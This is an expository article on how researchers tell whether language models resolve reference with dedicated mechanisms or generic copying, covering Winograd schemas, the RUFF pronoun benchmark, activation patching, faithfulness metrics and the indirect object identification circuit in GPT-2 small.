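# Does a language model use a special mechanism to resolve reference, or ordinary processing? How researchers tell the two apart

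## Coreference-like tasks and what "ordinary processing" means

Coreference is the relation between two expressions that refer to the same thing, as "Mary" and "she" may do. A large language model, a neural network trained on text to predict what comes next, has to track such relations constantly because the next word often depends on who or what an earlier word referred to. Researchers have built many tests of this ability. Some use pronouns, while in others the model must say which of two names completes a sentence, what a box contains, what a character in a story believes, or whether the model itself wrote a message. All these tasks are coreference-like, with or without a pronoun, because the answer depends on linking a later expression to something mentioned earlier.

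A model that passes such a test may have internal machinery dedicated to the task, or it may only use the copying and look-up that it applies to any text. Its answers alone often fit both explanations. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (Trinley, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) uses a passage that shows the difficulty. It opens with "The technician thought that they had been having a bad day". Next comes "The customer felt energetic; she had slept deeply", and the passage ends with "The technician said that ___", where the model must fill the gap with a pronoun.

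A rule that reuses the pronoun already given to the technician yields "they", one that repeats the latest pronoun yields "she", and one that follows only the stereotype of the job yields "he". The model's choice is therefore some evidence of how it chose. If we delete the customer and change "they" to "he", all three rules yield "he", so a correct answer would no longer show which one the model followed. For this reason, Gautam, Bingert and colleagues (2024), who devised the task, warned in *Robust Pronoun Fidelity with English LLMs* that plain repetition can be mistaken for reasoning.

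Researchers have used similar tasks to support much larger claims. They have asked models what a character in a story believes, as psychologists do with children, and some have taken good answers as a sign that the model represents other minds. In *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) placed the same text in a message attributed to the model, to its user or to the system prompt, and asked the model who wrote it. From the answers and the model's internal states, they infer a "functional self", defined as the capacity to tell information belonging to one's own role from information from elsewhere. A model's use of "I" can also mislead. *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) reports that, in text from a model without assistant training, 74 percent of the first-person statements by an AI came in continuations of a story about a chatbot, where "I" refers to a character.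 If the processes that fill the gap in the technician example also account for answers about beliefs or authorship, those answers alone do not support the larger claims.

### How a transformer predicts the next token

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each into a list of numbers, a vector. Every position in the text then has its own running vector, the residual stream. The model's components, arranged in layers, read from this stream and add their results back to it. In the notation of Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, and leaving out a rescaling step, layer $\ell$ does the following:

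$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \text{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \text{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

Here $h_{\ell-1}$ is the stream as it enters the layer and $h'_\ell$ is the stream once the attention part has written to it.

The attention part consists of several attention heads that run in parallel. Each head moves information from earlier positions to a later one. It computes a query vector at the later position and a key vector at each position it can read. The better a key matches the query, the larger the share of attention that position receives, and the shares sum to one. The head also computes a value vector at each position and adds the average of these values, weighted by the shares, to the stream at the later position. Queries and keys determine where a head reads, and values determine what it copies, so a researcher can change either one separately.

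A multi-layer perceptron (MLP) has access only to the current position's stream, while attention heads read the streams of all preceding positions (*Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control*, 2025). MLPs transform the information already in that stream, and some appear to retrieve stored facts.

After the last layer, the model converts the final position's vector into logits, one score for each token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. If "they", "she" and "he" had logits of 3, 2 and 1 and all other tokens had negligible probability, their probabilities would be about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Researchers often measure how strongly the model favours one answer over another by the difference between their logits, such as "they" minus "he".

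Only attention carries information between positions, so any model that answers "they" because of the first sentence must have attention heads that carry information from that sentence to the gap. We should therefore expect to find such heads whether the model uses a special mechanism or ordinary processing, unless it relies purely on stereotype.

### Ordinary routes to a right answer

A generic mechanism is internal machinery that a model uses across many unrelated tasks. A specific mechanism matters for the task in question but not for matched tasks that lack the relevant property. "Ordinary processing" means the generic kind, which can be quite sophisticated. *The broader spectrum of in-context learning* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2024) describes a continuum of tasks in which earlier text improves later prediction. It starts with reproducing an item after a delay, moves on to subject-verb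 agreement, choosing between two senses of a word, and pronoun resolution, and then to learning a new task from a few worked examples. The paper raises the possibility that these tasks partly share circuitry.

The simplest candidate is word association. It uses only the word "technician" from the passage, which may have appeared with "he" more often than with other pronouns in the training text. When the passage happens to match the stereotype, association gives the right answer without using the rest of the passage.

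Recency uses only a little of the text, favoring whichever pronoun came last. This often works because writers tend to stay with one person for a while, but it fails as soon as the text turns to someone else.

Induction copying is more structured. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) describe heads that continue a repeated pattern. If token A was followed by B earlier in the text, the head raises the logit of B at the next A. In the small models where they worked out the mechanism, it takes two heads in different layers. The first records at each position which token came before it. The second, the induction head, uses those records to attend to the position just after the previous A and copies the token there. The rule holds whatever A and B are, so it works on repeated sequences of random tokens that were not in the model's training data.

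This rule gives the correct answer on the technician passage. The token just before the gap is "that", which occurs once earlier, in "thought that they", so literal copying yields "they" without linking the pronoun to the technician. If the middle sentence read "The customer felt that she had slept deeply", the rule would have two conflicting precedents, "they" and "she". A test can therefore rule out recency and stereotype as explanations and still be passed by a copying rule.

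Researchers are less sure how much of a large model's behaviour induction heads explain. When Olsson and colleagues removed heads one at a time from small models, the models used context less well, which is causal evidence. Their evidence for large models was mostly correlational. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) found heads that copy whole words as units of meaning, alongside the heads that copy token by token. When the researchers disabled the token-level heads, models paraphrased text they would otherwise have repeated verbatim.

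Entity binding links an entity to its attributes, such as "box F" to "apple", or the technician to "they". *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (2023) proposes that the model attaches the same abstract tag, called a binding ID, to an entity and its attribute, and answers a query by retrieving the attribute with the matching tag. When the experimenters swapped the internal activations of two attributes, each attribute stayed bound to its original entity, as expected if the model matches tags and ignores position. Across nine models and ten tasks, *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) finds that models also retrieve by order of mention, which works well for entities near the beginning or end of a list but becomes unreliable in the middle. There, models rely on two further mechanisms, one that finds the item through its bound partner and one that points directly to the item.

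General coreference resolution is the most complex of these processes because it has to work even when there is no earlier pronoun to copy and the deciding clue is a matter of meaning. Lampinen and colleagues discuss a well-known test sentence in which a trophy does not fit in a suitcase because "it" is too big. Replacing "big" with "small" makes "it" refer to the suitcase. Neither recency nor a stored tag can settle which object is meant, so the model must combine grammar with knowledge about containers. *A Circuit for Plural Reference* (2026) identifies parts of such a mechanism, "pronoun selection" heads that attend to the possible antecedents of the pronoun the model is about to produce. Even a full resolver would still be ordinary processing in the relevant sense, since the model would use it on any text with pronouns.

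### Three senses of reduction

To claim that a model's performance "is just" ordinary processing can mean several things, and each calls for its own evidence.

"Ordinary processing" may mean that a simpler rule predicts the same outputs. If a model answers "she" after the customer's sentence and switches to "he" whenever the customer becomes "he", recency is enough to predict its behaviour. The model's answers alone can establish this if the test includes items on which the rival rules disagree. But they don't show how the model produces them. On the technician passage, a model that binds people to pronouns gives the same answer as one that copies whatever followed "that".

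"Ordinary processing" may mean that the same components handle both tasks, so the heads that fill the technician's gap also output the contents of box F. Establishing that takes experiments on the model's internals, and the result is easy to over-read because two tasks can share the heads that copy an answer but select that answer differently. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) compared a task about names with one about the colours of objects and found that largely the same heads copied the final answer in both. In the names task, other heads steered the copying by suppressing the name that had already occurred twice, while in the colours task a different group steered it towards the object in question.

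"Ordinary processing" may also mean that the same algorithm runs on different content. "Find the entry with this entity's tag and return what is stored with it" would work for tracking what is in a box and for resolving a pronoun, and possibly for tracking a character's beliefs. A model could in principle have two copies of that algorithm in different attention heads, each used for a different task. The algorithm would then be generic even though the heads running it were task-specific.

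The difference between components and algorithm follows an old division in cognitive science. David Marr, who studied vision, distinguished the problem a system solves, the algorithm it uses, and the physical parts that carry out the algorithm. *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) recommends this scheme for studying neural networks. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) similarly separates the "what" of an explanation (the algorithm) from the "where" (the part of the network that carries it out). The scheme fits neural networks imperfectly because training shapes the algorithm and the parts together. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) cautions that such networks blur the line between the two.

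A model may also combine generic parts with one special addition, rather than relying entirely on ordinary processing or on a dedicated mechanism. Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, describe belief tracking as general look-up steps, with a further step when the story specifies who can see whom. In a mixed case like this, only the addition can be called specific to the task. The task also depends on the generic parts, so damaging one of them will make the ability collapse even though that part isn't special to it.

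### Ablation, activation patching and circuits

Ablation removes a component's contribution to see what the model does worse without it. The crudest version sets the component's output to zero. In *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025) object that activations are rarely zero in normal operation, so zeroing one may put the model in a state unlike any it encountered in training. Performance can then fall even if the component had no part in the task. Replacing the output with its average over many inputs is less disruptive, but it can cause the same problem.

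Another weakness of ablation is that it does not show what the component was for, and no choice of replacement value fully fixes this. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) use the prompt "The Colosseum is in", which the model completes with "Rome". The model's activations encode that the text is in English, that it states a location, and that the landmark is the Colosseum. Losing any of this information could make the answer wrong.

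Activation patching, also known as an interchange intervention, is more selective. The experimenter runs the model on a source prompt, "The Louvre is in", and saves the activations, then runs it on the Colosseum prompt, replaces one component's output with the saved version, and measures how far the logits move from "Rome" towards "Paris". Repeating this for every component gives a map of where the landmark matters. Both prompts are English statements about location, so patching the components that handle those features barely changes their outputs, and they do not show up on the map.

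That selectivity limits what patching can show about whether a mechanism is generic or specific. Patching between two versions of the technician passage, one with "they" and one with "he", would find whatever carries the pronoun's identity. It would miss any mechanism that treats both versions alike, such as a general routine for finding the right person. It also wouldn't show whether the components it did find carry only pronouns. The experimenter would need a different contrast or task to test that.

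The direction of copying also matters. Copying activations from an intact run into a corrupted one tests whether they suffice to restore the answer, while copying from the corrupted run into the intact one tests whether the answer depends on the activations that were replaced. Heimersheim and Nanda show with toy examples that the two tests can give different results. If an output needs both A and B, restoring A alone achieves nothing, but corrupting A alone breaks the output. If either is enough, restoring A alone restores the output, but corrupting A alone has no effect because B still produces it. Real models contain such redundancy. In one case that Heimersheim and Nanda cite, backup components compensated for about 70 percent of the lost effect when researchers disabled the usual ones, so an ablation would have shown less than a third of the original contribution.

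Researchers assemble such findings into a circuit, a small part of the model's computational graph that suffices for its behaviour on a task. The graph's nodes are heads and MLPs, and its edges carry the output of one node to another. Hanna and colleagues report that circuits generally make up no more than 5 percent of a model. To check a proposed circuit, they run the model on the intact input but replace the activations on every edge outside the circuit with those from a corrupted input that calls for a different answer. If the circuit suffices for the task, the model's behaviour should stay the same.

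Faithfulness measures how nearly it does so:

$$F = \frac{m_C - m_0}{m - m_0}$$

Here $m$ is the full model's score on the task, $m_C$ is the score with everything outside the circuit corrupted, and $m_0$ is the score with the whole model corrupted. Suppose the score is the logit of "they" minus the logit of "he". On the technician passage the full model scores 3. With "he" in place of "they" in the first sentence, the corrupted run scores −2. If the circuit alone scores 2.25, then

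$$F = \frac{2.25 - (-2)}{3 - (-2)} = \frac{4.25}{5} = 0.85$$

so the circuit recovers 85 percent of the distance between the corrupted model and the intact one. The simpler ratio 2.25/3 would give 75 percent and would ignore the fact that a circuit containing nothing scores −2, well below zero. A value under 1 means that some useful edges are missing. A value over 1, which a circuit score of 3.5 would produce here, suggests that the circuit has left out edges that work against the correct answer. Hanna and colleagues looked for the smallest circuit that reached at least 0.85, because the last few points require a long tail of edges that each contribute very little.

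A faithfulness score depends on how the experimenter measures it. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) lists six choices in an ablation, including whether to cut nodes or edges, what to replace them with, and at which token positions. No two of the earlier studies it compares made the same six choices. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) also finds that changing the method or metric can lead to different interpretations. A faithfulness of 0.85 in one study is therefore not directly comparable with 0.85 in another. Even if every method gave the same score, it would apply to only one task. The circuit that fills the gap in the technician example might do just as well at naming the contents of box F, but we couldn't tell from its score on pronouns.

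## Behavioural tests in which simple rules and real resolution disagree

The technician passage is informative because rival rules fill its gap differently. If few items in a test have this property, the total score may not show which rule a model follows. Suppose a test has 100 similar passages, each with a gap for a pronoun. In 90 of them, the last pronoun before the gap refers to the right person. In the other 10, an intervening sentence about someone else uses a different pronoun. A rule that repeats the latest pronoun scores 90 percent, and so does a model that keeps track of people but gets one in ten passages of each kind wrong.

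The two come apart once we score the conflicting passages separately. Let $a$ be the accuracy where recency gives the right answer and $c$ the accuracy where it gives the wrong one. The total is

$$S = 0.9a + 0.1c$$

The recency rule has $a = 1$ and $c = 0$, while the imperfect tracker has $a = c = 0.9$. They differ mainly in $c$, which is measured here on only ten passages. A model that chooses at random between two pronouns gets at least seven of those ten right about 17 percent of the time, so even $c = 0.7$ would be weak evidence of tracking. A better test would have many more conflicts, or would set up every item so that the shortcut fails as often as it works.

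### Winograd schemas and their shortcuts

The computer scientist Terry Winograd gave an example in 1972. In "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence", "they" refers to the councilmen. If we replace "feared" with "advocated", "they" refers to the demonstrators. In 2012 Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern proposed a test made of such pairs, which they called Winograd schemas, in *The Winograd Schema Challenge*. The trophy and suitcase sentences are one schema. In another, Joan thanks Susan for all the help "she" had given, where "she" refers to Susan. If we change "given" to "received", "she" refers to Joan.

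The two sentences of a schema differ in only a word or two, so a rule that ignores the difference gives the same answer both times and is wrong once. Kocijan, Davis and colleagues (2022) point out in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* that if the examiner picks one sentence of each pair at random, the recency rule has exactly a 50 percent chance of being right. Levesque and colleagues also wanted the schemas to be "Google-proof", meaning that word statistics from a large body of text should not help much. They warned against a sentence in which women stop taking pills because "they" were pregnant, since pills cannot be pregnant. In a sentence about a racecar zooming past a school bus, they replaced the racecar with a delivery truck because racecars are too strongly associated with speed.

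The problems looked hard for several years. In a 2016 competition, the best of six systems scored 58 percent on 60 related pronoun problems. By November 2019, a language model had reached 90.1 percent on the standard collection of 273 schema sentences, close to the human level of about 95 percent. Kocijan and colleagues, including two of the three people who wrote the 2012 paper, accept that models have largely overcome the challenge but deny that this demonstrates commonsense reasoning.

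Some of the success came from word associations that the test was meant to exclude. Trichelair, Emami and colleagues (2018), in *How Reasonable are Common-Sense Reasoning Tasks*, judged that such associations reveal the answer in 13.5 percent of the sentences. In one of them, a tree crashes through a roof and the owner has to get "it" repaired, and people talk about repairing roofs more often than repairing trees. The study's largest version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, scored 91.9 percent on these sentences and 65.7 percent on the rest. Its overall score was 69.2 percent, so the associations added only about three and a half points, and most of its performance above chance had some other source.

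Trichelair and colleagues also tested whether models prefer particular names. In a sentence saying that Emma did not pass the ball to Janie although "she" saw that Janie was open, "she" refers to Emma. If the two names are exchanged, the answer should change to Janie. The names could be exchanged sensibly in 131 sentences. GPT-2 got 89 of these right before the exchange and 81 after, a modest drop, but it changed its answer in only 63 percent of cases. A combination of 14 earlier language models did so in 44 percent, below the 50 percent expected from random guessing.

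In *Back to Square One*, Elazar, Zhang and colleagues (2021) proposed giving a model a point only if it gets both sentences of a pair right, which lowers the score for guessing from 50 percent to 25. They applied this scoring to a RoBERTa model they had trained on Winogrande, a collection of some 40,000 schema-like sentences written by crowdworkers. Its score on the original schemas fell from 89.7 to 79.4 percent. The change in scoring accounts for nearly all of that fall, so the fall is little evidence that the model relied on a shortcut. A model with the same accuracy on single sentences, and with errors scattered at random, would get both sentences right in $0.897^2$, or about 80 percent, of pairs.

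Paired scoring reveals more about weaker models. Elazar and colleagues tested BERT, an older model not trained on schemas. They replaced the pronoun in each sentence with the correct noun and had BERT choose between the two words that distinguish the pair, such as "large" and "small". The smaller version of BERT was right on 56.5 percent of the sentences but only 15.2 percent of the pairs, so it must have chosen the same word for both sentences in about 83 percent of pairs. Scoring each sentence separately made this fixed preference look slightly better than guessing.

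The same researchers also tested the trained RoBERTa on fragments from which nobody could work out the answer. They either removed both candidate nouns or kept only the clause with the pronoun, such as "because it is too large", and had the model choose between the candidates. RoBERTa still got 40.4 percent of pairs right without the nouns and 33.9 percent from the clause alone. Without the sentences that Trichelair and colleagues had flagged, these figures fell to 34.4 and 25 percent, so some cues had escaped human readers. RoBERTa may also have memorised a few schemas, since it solved even the trophy pair from fragments, and that example appears all over the web. But RoBERTa got 79.4 percent of pairs right when the sentences were intact, and leftover cues of this kind cannot explain a gap that large.

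### Keeping a pronoun after a distraction

The technician passage comes from the pronoun fidelity test of Gautam and colleagues. Whenever a passage in this test mentions a second person, that person has a different pronoun from the first, so a pure recency rule scores zero on these passages. The dataset, called RUFF, combines 60 occupations, three grammatical forms and four sets of pronouns ("he", "she", singular "they" and the newer gender-neutral "xe") with up to five sentences about the other person, giving over 5 million passages. The researchers tested 37 models on samples of 2,160 passages. For most models, they filled the gap with each of the four pronouns in turn and took the most probable version as the answer, so random guessing would score 25 percent. Two people who tried 600 passages each scored 99.8 percent.

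The best model reached 95 percent accuracy when the text mentioned no second person. Adding one sentence about someone else cut accuracy by 34 percentage points on average. Models that process text from left to right, as nearly all current ones do, got steadily worse as more such sentences were added. The largest of them, Llama-2 with 70 billion parameters, fell to 37 percent with five. Encoder models, which also process the text after the gap, did worst with one distracting sentence and partly recovered with more, and MosaicBERT scored 87 percent with five. Even Llama-2 did better than a pure recency rule would have, so it must have used the first sentence to some extent.

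Gautam and colleagues also recorded which pronoun each model chose when given only the last sentence. They could then check whether a wrong answer repeated the other person's pronoun or matched this default. They excluded errors where the two pronouns were the same, because those errors could not separate the two explanations. Between 74 and 93 percent of the remaining errors fit one of the two. In left-to-right models, the share of errors that repeated the other person's pronoun rose with the number of distracting sentences, reaching nearly 85 percent.

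The right pronoun always comes first in RUFF's passages, so a model could score 100 percent by repeating the first pronoun, as RUFF's designers acknowledge. The finding that models fail still holds, since a model that used this rule would have passed, but a high score would not by itself show that a model had resolved the reference. Moving the customer's sentence to the front of the technician passage would make the rule give the wrong answer, because the first pronoun would then be the customer's "she".

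*Training in Step-by-Step Formal Reasoning Improves Pronominal Reasoning in Language Models* (Gautam, 2026) compared six open models of 1.5 to 70 billion parameters with versions that the company DeepSeek had trained further on 800,000 examples, three quarters of them worked reasoning in mathematics, code and logic. In three of the six datasets, the model had to say whom a pronoun refers to. In the other three, two of them from RUFF, it had to supply the pronoun. Accuracy rose on all six, by a relative average of 31 percent, equivalent to a rise from 40 to 52 percent. Most models still scored only just above random choice where such a baseline applied.

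Some of the gain had little to do with pronouns, because five of the six original models had not been trained to follow instructions and often gave no usable answer. One of these, with 8 billion parameters, improved by 68 percent. The 70-billion-parameter model, which had already been trained to follow instructions, gained less on identifying people and got worse on two of the datasets that call for a pronoun. Gautam then compared several versions of the smaller models. Ordinary instruction training helped more than DeepSeek's reasoning examples with supplying pronouns, but the reasoning examples helped more with identifying the person. The case that reasoning training improves reference is therefore stronger for identifying the person.

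The improved models' written reasoning gives only limited insight into how they reach their answers. Among 116 answers that changed from wrong to right, 78 percent came with plausible reasoning, though some of these relied on sentence position or gender stereotypes. Gautam also cautions that reasoning that looks plausible can differ from what the model relied on.

### When one noun reverses the reading

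In RUFF, the answer is always a pronoun that the passage has already used for the right person. *The emergence of flexible perspective reasoning in large language models* (Leon Villagra, Simovic and Chambers, 2025) studies sentences in which the reader has to consider who knows what. In "Mary asked her daughter Sally if she understood the assignment", people overwhelmingly take "she" to be Sally. If Mary asks her tutor instead, they prefer Mary.

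A rule that picks the subject of the sentence gives Mary in both cases, while one that picks the nearest person gives the daughter in the first and the tutor in the second. Each rule is right once, as with a Winograd schema, so only correct answers in both cases rule out the two rules. Leon Villagra and colleagues attribute people's answers to an inference about who has the relevant information. The daughter, Sally, knows whether she understood her homework, and a tutor can judge whether Mary understood hers.

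But word association could produce the same reversal. A daughter is more likely to be a student than her mother, and Mary is more likely to be a student than her tutor, so a rule that links "assignment" to the most likely student also gives the human answers. Another variant might distinguish this rule from real resolution. In "Mary told her daughter that she understood the assignment", Mary has the information, so most readers would probably choose her, but the rule still gives the daughter.

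Leon Villagra and colleagues compared models with people. They also altered activations in the layers that influence the choice, and followed models through training to see when a preference for subjects appears and when the more flexible reading emerges. Stories about false beliefs also depend on who knows what, but they span several sentences.

### What a coreference score measures

Porada (2025), in *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding*, argues that success on a difficult test often supports a much narrower conclusion than that a model has a general ability to resolve reference. Porada borrows a distinction from the social sciences between what researchers want to measure, such as intelligence, and the observations they infer it from.

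Datasets define coreference differently. PreCo, a collection of English exam texts, treats two mentions of "trees" in general as coreferent, while OntoNotes, long the standard dataset, typically does not. PreCo also links "he" with "the teacher" in "he is the teacher", and OntoNotes does not. A model that has learned the OntoNotes conventions therefore loses points on PreCo even if it understands the text, so part of what looks like a failure to generalise may be a difference in definition.

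A further difficulty is that two tests of the same ability can rank models differently. Porada formalises what researchers usually assume about hard test sets. Let $U(\theta, C)$ be the performance of model $\theta$ on a hard set $C$, let $\phi$ be another model, and let $D$ be another dataset for the same task. The assumption is

$$U(\theta, C) > U(\phi, C) \implies U(\theta, D) > U(\phi, D)$$

In words, the model that does better on the hard set should also do better elsewhere. Porada tested this on 11 datasets, six of natural text and five in the style of Winograd schemas. One comparison was between Llama 3.1 70B, prompted with 32 worked examples, and Maverick, a specialised coreference system trained on OntoNotes. The table gives the accuracy of Llama, Maverick and a combined system on three of the datasets.

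| Dataset | Llama 3.1 70B | Maverick | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Winograd schemas | 0.82 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| OntoGUM (natural text) | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| PreCo (natural text) | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.95 |

Llama does better than Maverick on the schemas but worse on natural text, so results on hard sets don't always predict results on natural text. A combined system that uses Maverick for pronouns whose referent comes up repeatedly and Llama for the others does at least as well as either alone, which suggests that the two fail on different pronouns. Results on hard sets did predict results on natural text when Porada compared language models with an older system built from hand-written rules, so hard sets are still of some use as a guide.

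Porada tentatively suggests that a schema lets a model try each noun in place of the pronoun and keep the likelier sentence. This is close to the prediction task on which language models train, but many pronouns in ordinary text do not work that way. Neglect of grammatical gender and number does not seem to explain Llama's results, because accuracy on one natural-text dataset moved only from 0.86 to 0.87 when the prompt stated the gender, and to 0.85 when it stated the number. Porada leaves open that other prompts or larger models would close the gap, so the result is mainly a warning about inference from scores. Success on schemas alone is thin support for the claim that a model has a general mechanism for reference, because a method suited to schemas would also succeed.

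### Identical answers from different mechanisms

Researchers can always add better test items, and each can eliminate a rule that answers it wrongly. But no item can separate mechanisms that always give the same answers. One model might attach "they" to the technician as soon as it reads the first sentence, then retrieve it at the gap. Another might attach nothing in advance and, at the gap, search back for the technician's sentence and find the pronoun there. If both work without error, their answers will match on every possible passage. For this reason, Trinley and colleagues used the pronoun fidelity task to study the mechanisms inside the models rather than their answers.

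## Circuits traced for a single reference task

Indirect object identification (IOI) is the most closely studied reference task inside a language model. The model has to supply the last word of a sentence that begins, for example, "When Mary and John went to the store" and continues "John gave a bottle of milk to". The answer is "Mary", the indirect object (the person who receives something). No pronoun appears, but the task resembles coreference because the model must connect the second "John" with the first to identify the other person.

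In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) traced how GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 attention heads each, does this task. They generated test sentences by filling 15 templates with random names, places and objects. Across 100,000 sentences, the model gave the right name a higher logit than the wrong one 99.3 percent of the time, and the average difference was 3.56.

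### How GPT-2 small finds the remaining name

Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output with path patching, a form of activation patching that isolates direct connections. They took one head's output from a run on the same sentence with three unrelated names and sent it only to a chosen destination, such as the logits or another head's query, while holding the other heads at their normal outputs. If the logit difference fell sharply, the destination depended directly on that head.

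Researchers traced a single reference task to a circuit of 26 attention heads in seven groups. Together, the heads detect that a name is repeated, steer attention away from it, and copy the remaining name.

| Group | Heads | Role in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate token heads | 3 | At the second "John", attend to the first and pass on its position |
| Previous token heads | 2 | At "went", record that "John" came just before |
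| Induction heads | 4 | At the second "John", use that record to attend to "went", and signal that "John" is repeated |
| S-inhibition heads | 4 | At the final "to", read these signals and steer the name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover heads | 3 | At the final "to", attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
| Negative name mover heads | 2 | Lower the logit of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover heads | 8 | Take over the copying if the name movers are disabled |

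An induction head would ordinarily raise the logit of "went" after the second "John", because "went" followed the first. In this circuit, later heads instead use its output to locate the first "John".

The name movers copy almost any name they attend to, so the choice between "Mary" and "John" depends on where they attend. The S-inhibition heads (S stands for the subject, "John") control this with two signals. One carries the name to avoid and the other the position to avoid. Wang and colleagues separated the two by patching in S-inhibition outputs from altered sentences, and found that a simple sum approximates the resulting logit difference $D$:

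$$D \approx 2.31\,p + 0.99\,t$$

Here $p$ is 1 if the position signal is intact and −1 if it points to the other name's position. Similarly, $t$ is 1 if the name signal is intact, 0 if it carries an unrelated name, and −1 if it carries the other name. With both signals intact, the formula gives 3.30, near the measured 3.55. With only the position signal reversed, the formula gives −1.32 and the measured value is −0.99. Both are negative, which means the model prefers "John" even though the name signal still marks "John" as the name to avoid. The circuit therefore relies more on where the repeated name appeared than on which name it was.

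Wang and colleagues discovered the backup heads when they disabled all three name movers to check whether they had missed any similar heads. To their surprise, the logit difference fell by only 5 percent, because other heads had taken over the copying.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues ran three tests on the circuit, including one for faithfulness, which compares the circuit's average logit difference with the full model's. To measure the circuit alone, they fixed the output of every head outside it at an average. They computed these averages from sentences with three different names, because averages over IOI sentences would still have carried the information that some name was repeated. The circuit scored about 3.10 and the full model 3.56, a faithfulness of 87 percent when measured as the ratio of the two.

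Faithfulness can miss redundant parts. If a model has two separate routes to the answer and either is enough, a circuit with only one of them is perfectly faithful but describes half of the mechanism. The completeness test therefore removes the same set of heads $K$ from both the circuit and the model and compares what is left:

$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$$

In a complete circuit, this difference is small for every choice of $K$. It was small when Wang and colleagues removed random sets of heads or whole groups of them. But when they searched for the most damaging sets, adding one head at a time, the difference reached 3.09, nearly as large as the model's normal score. These sets mixed heads from several groups, so it was hard to tell from them what the circuit was missing.

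Minimality asks whether each head in the circuit earns its place. For a head $v$, the experimenter looks for a set $K$ such that removing $v$ as well as $K$ changes the score:

$$|F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - F(C \setminus K)|$$

For example, after three of the four S-inhibition heads were removed, removing the last one (head 10 of layer 8, written 8.10) lowered the score from 1.01 to 0.24, a drop equal to 22 percent of the full model's logit difference. Every head passed the test with a change of at least 1 percent, though some of the backup heads barely passed. A smaller circuit of 13 heads, without the backup and negative name movers, was about as faithful as the full circuit, but removing heads at random showed that it was incomplete.

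The circuit's original 26 heads also leave out much of what causes GPT-2's rare errors, though they account well for its correct answers. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) tested the circuit on sentences the model had answered correctly and on sentences where it had chosen the wrong name. Under mean ablation, the circuit matched 99.5 percent of the model's right answers but only 15 percent of its errors. Since there were only two names to choose from, it gave the correct answer in the other 85 percent of the cases where the model failed. On a fresh set of 26,000 sentences, restoring 63 more head-position combinations raised the share of errors reproduced from 14 to 75 percent, while agreement on right answers fell by less than half a percentage point.

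The circuit also leaves out the MLPs. Wang and colleagues kept these running normally and did not analyse them in detail, but when they disabled every MLP after the first layer, the model preferred the wrong name.

All of these tests use IOI sentences, so passing them does not show whether the heads are generic or specific.

### Does the circuit identify indirect objects?

The name "indirect object identification" describes the task but does not establish how a model does it. In the example, a model could arrive at "Mary" by at least three rules: find the recipient of the milk, exclude the subject of the last clause, or copy the name that was not repeated. Sentences from the 15 templates cannot distinguish these rules because the recipient is always the name that occurs once.

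To separate the effects of repetition and grammatical role, Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the clause in which John gives the milk, so that both names were repeated. The share of wrong answers rose from 0.7 to 23 percent, which shows that repetition influences the model's choice. A model that relied on grammatical roles should have done as well as before, because Mary was still the recipient and John the subject. The added length does not explain the increase, since errors fell to 0.4 percent when the added sentence was about John.

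But a rule that only removes repeated names would have no name left to copy here, and GPT-2 was still right 77 percent of the time. To find out how, Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, first ran the original circuit on similar sentences. The circuit did better than the model, with a logit difference of 2.72 against 2.12. When "Mary" occurred three times, the gap widened, with 3.17 for the circuit and 1.23 for the model.

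The circuit's advantage was an artefact of the ablation. In the original sentences, the duplicate token heads needed only the connection from the second "John", so the ablation kept that connection and replaced those from other words with averages. In the new sentences, this removed the evidence that "Mary" was also repeated, leaving "John" as the only name to suppress.

When Nainani and colleagues traced the circuit again on the new sentences, they found the same 26 heads, with 10 connections added to the original 110. The added connections carry the information that "Mary" is also repeated, which works against the right answer. Part of the model's remaining success depends on the order of the names. Head 2.2, one of the previous token heads, responds mostly to whichever name comes first, and the model does better when that name is the recipient's.

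Grammatical roles may still contribute. Two of the four S-inhibition heads attend mainly to the "John" in the last clause even when "Mary" is repeated too. They might be tracking the subject, or just the latest repeated name. A sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John, who had heard Mary sneeze, gave a tissue to" could help distinguish these possibilities, because the latest repeated name is "Mary" but the subject is "John". Another useful test would be "Mary and John argued, and afterwards John forgave", where the expected answer, "Mary", is a direct object. If the same heads produce the answer there, "indirect object" is too narrow a label.

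The individual heads also work on text without indirect objects. Wang and colleagues ran GPT-2 on random tokens repeated in the same order, which have no grammar. Two of the duplicate token heads were among the three heads in the model that attended most to earlier copies of the current token. The two previous token heads attended to the preceding token more than any other heads did, and most of the name movers helped to predict the next token of the repeated sequence. Merullo and colleagues also found that a colour task uses largely the same copying heads.

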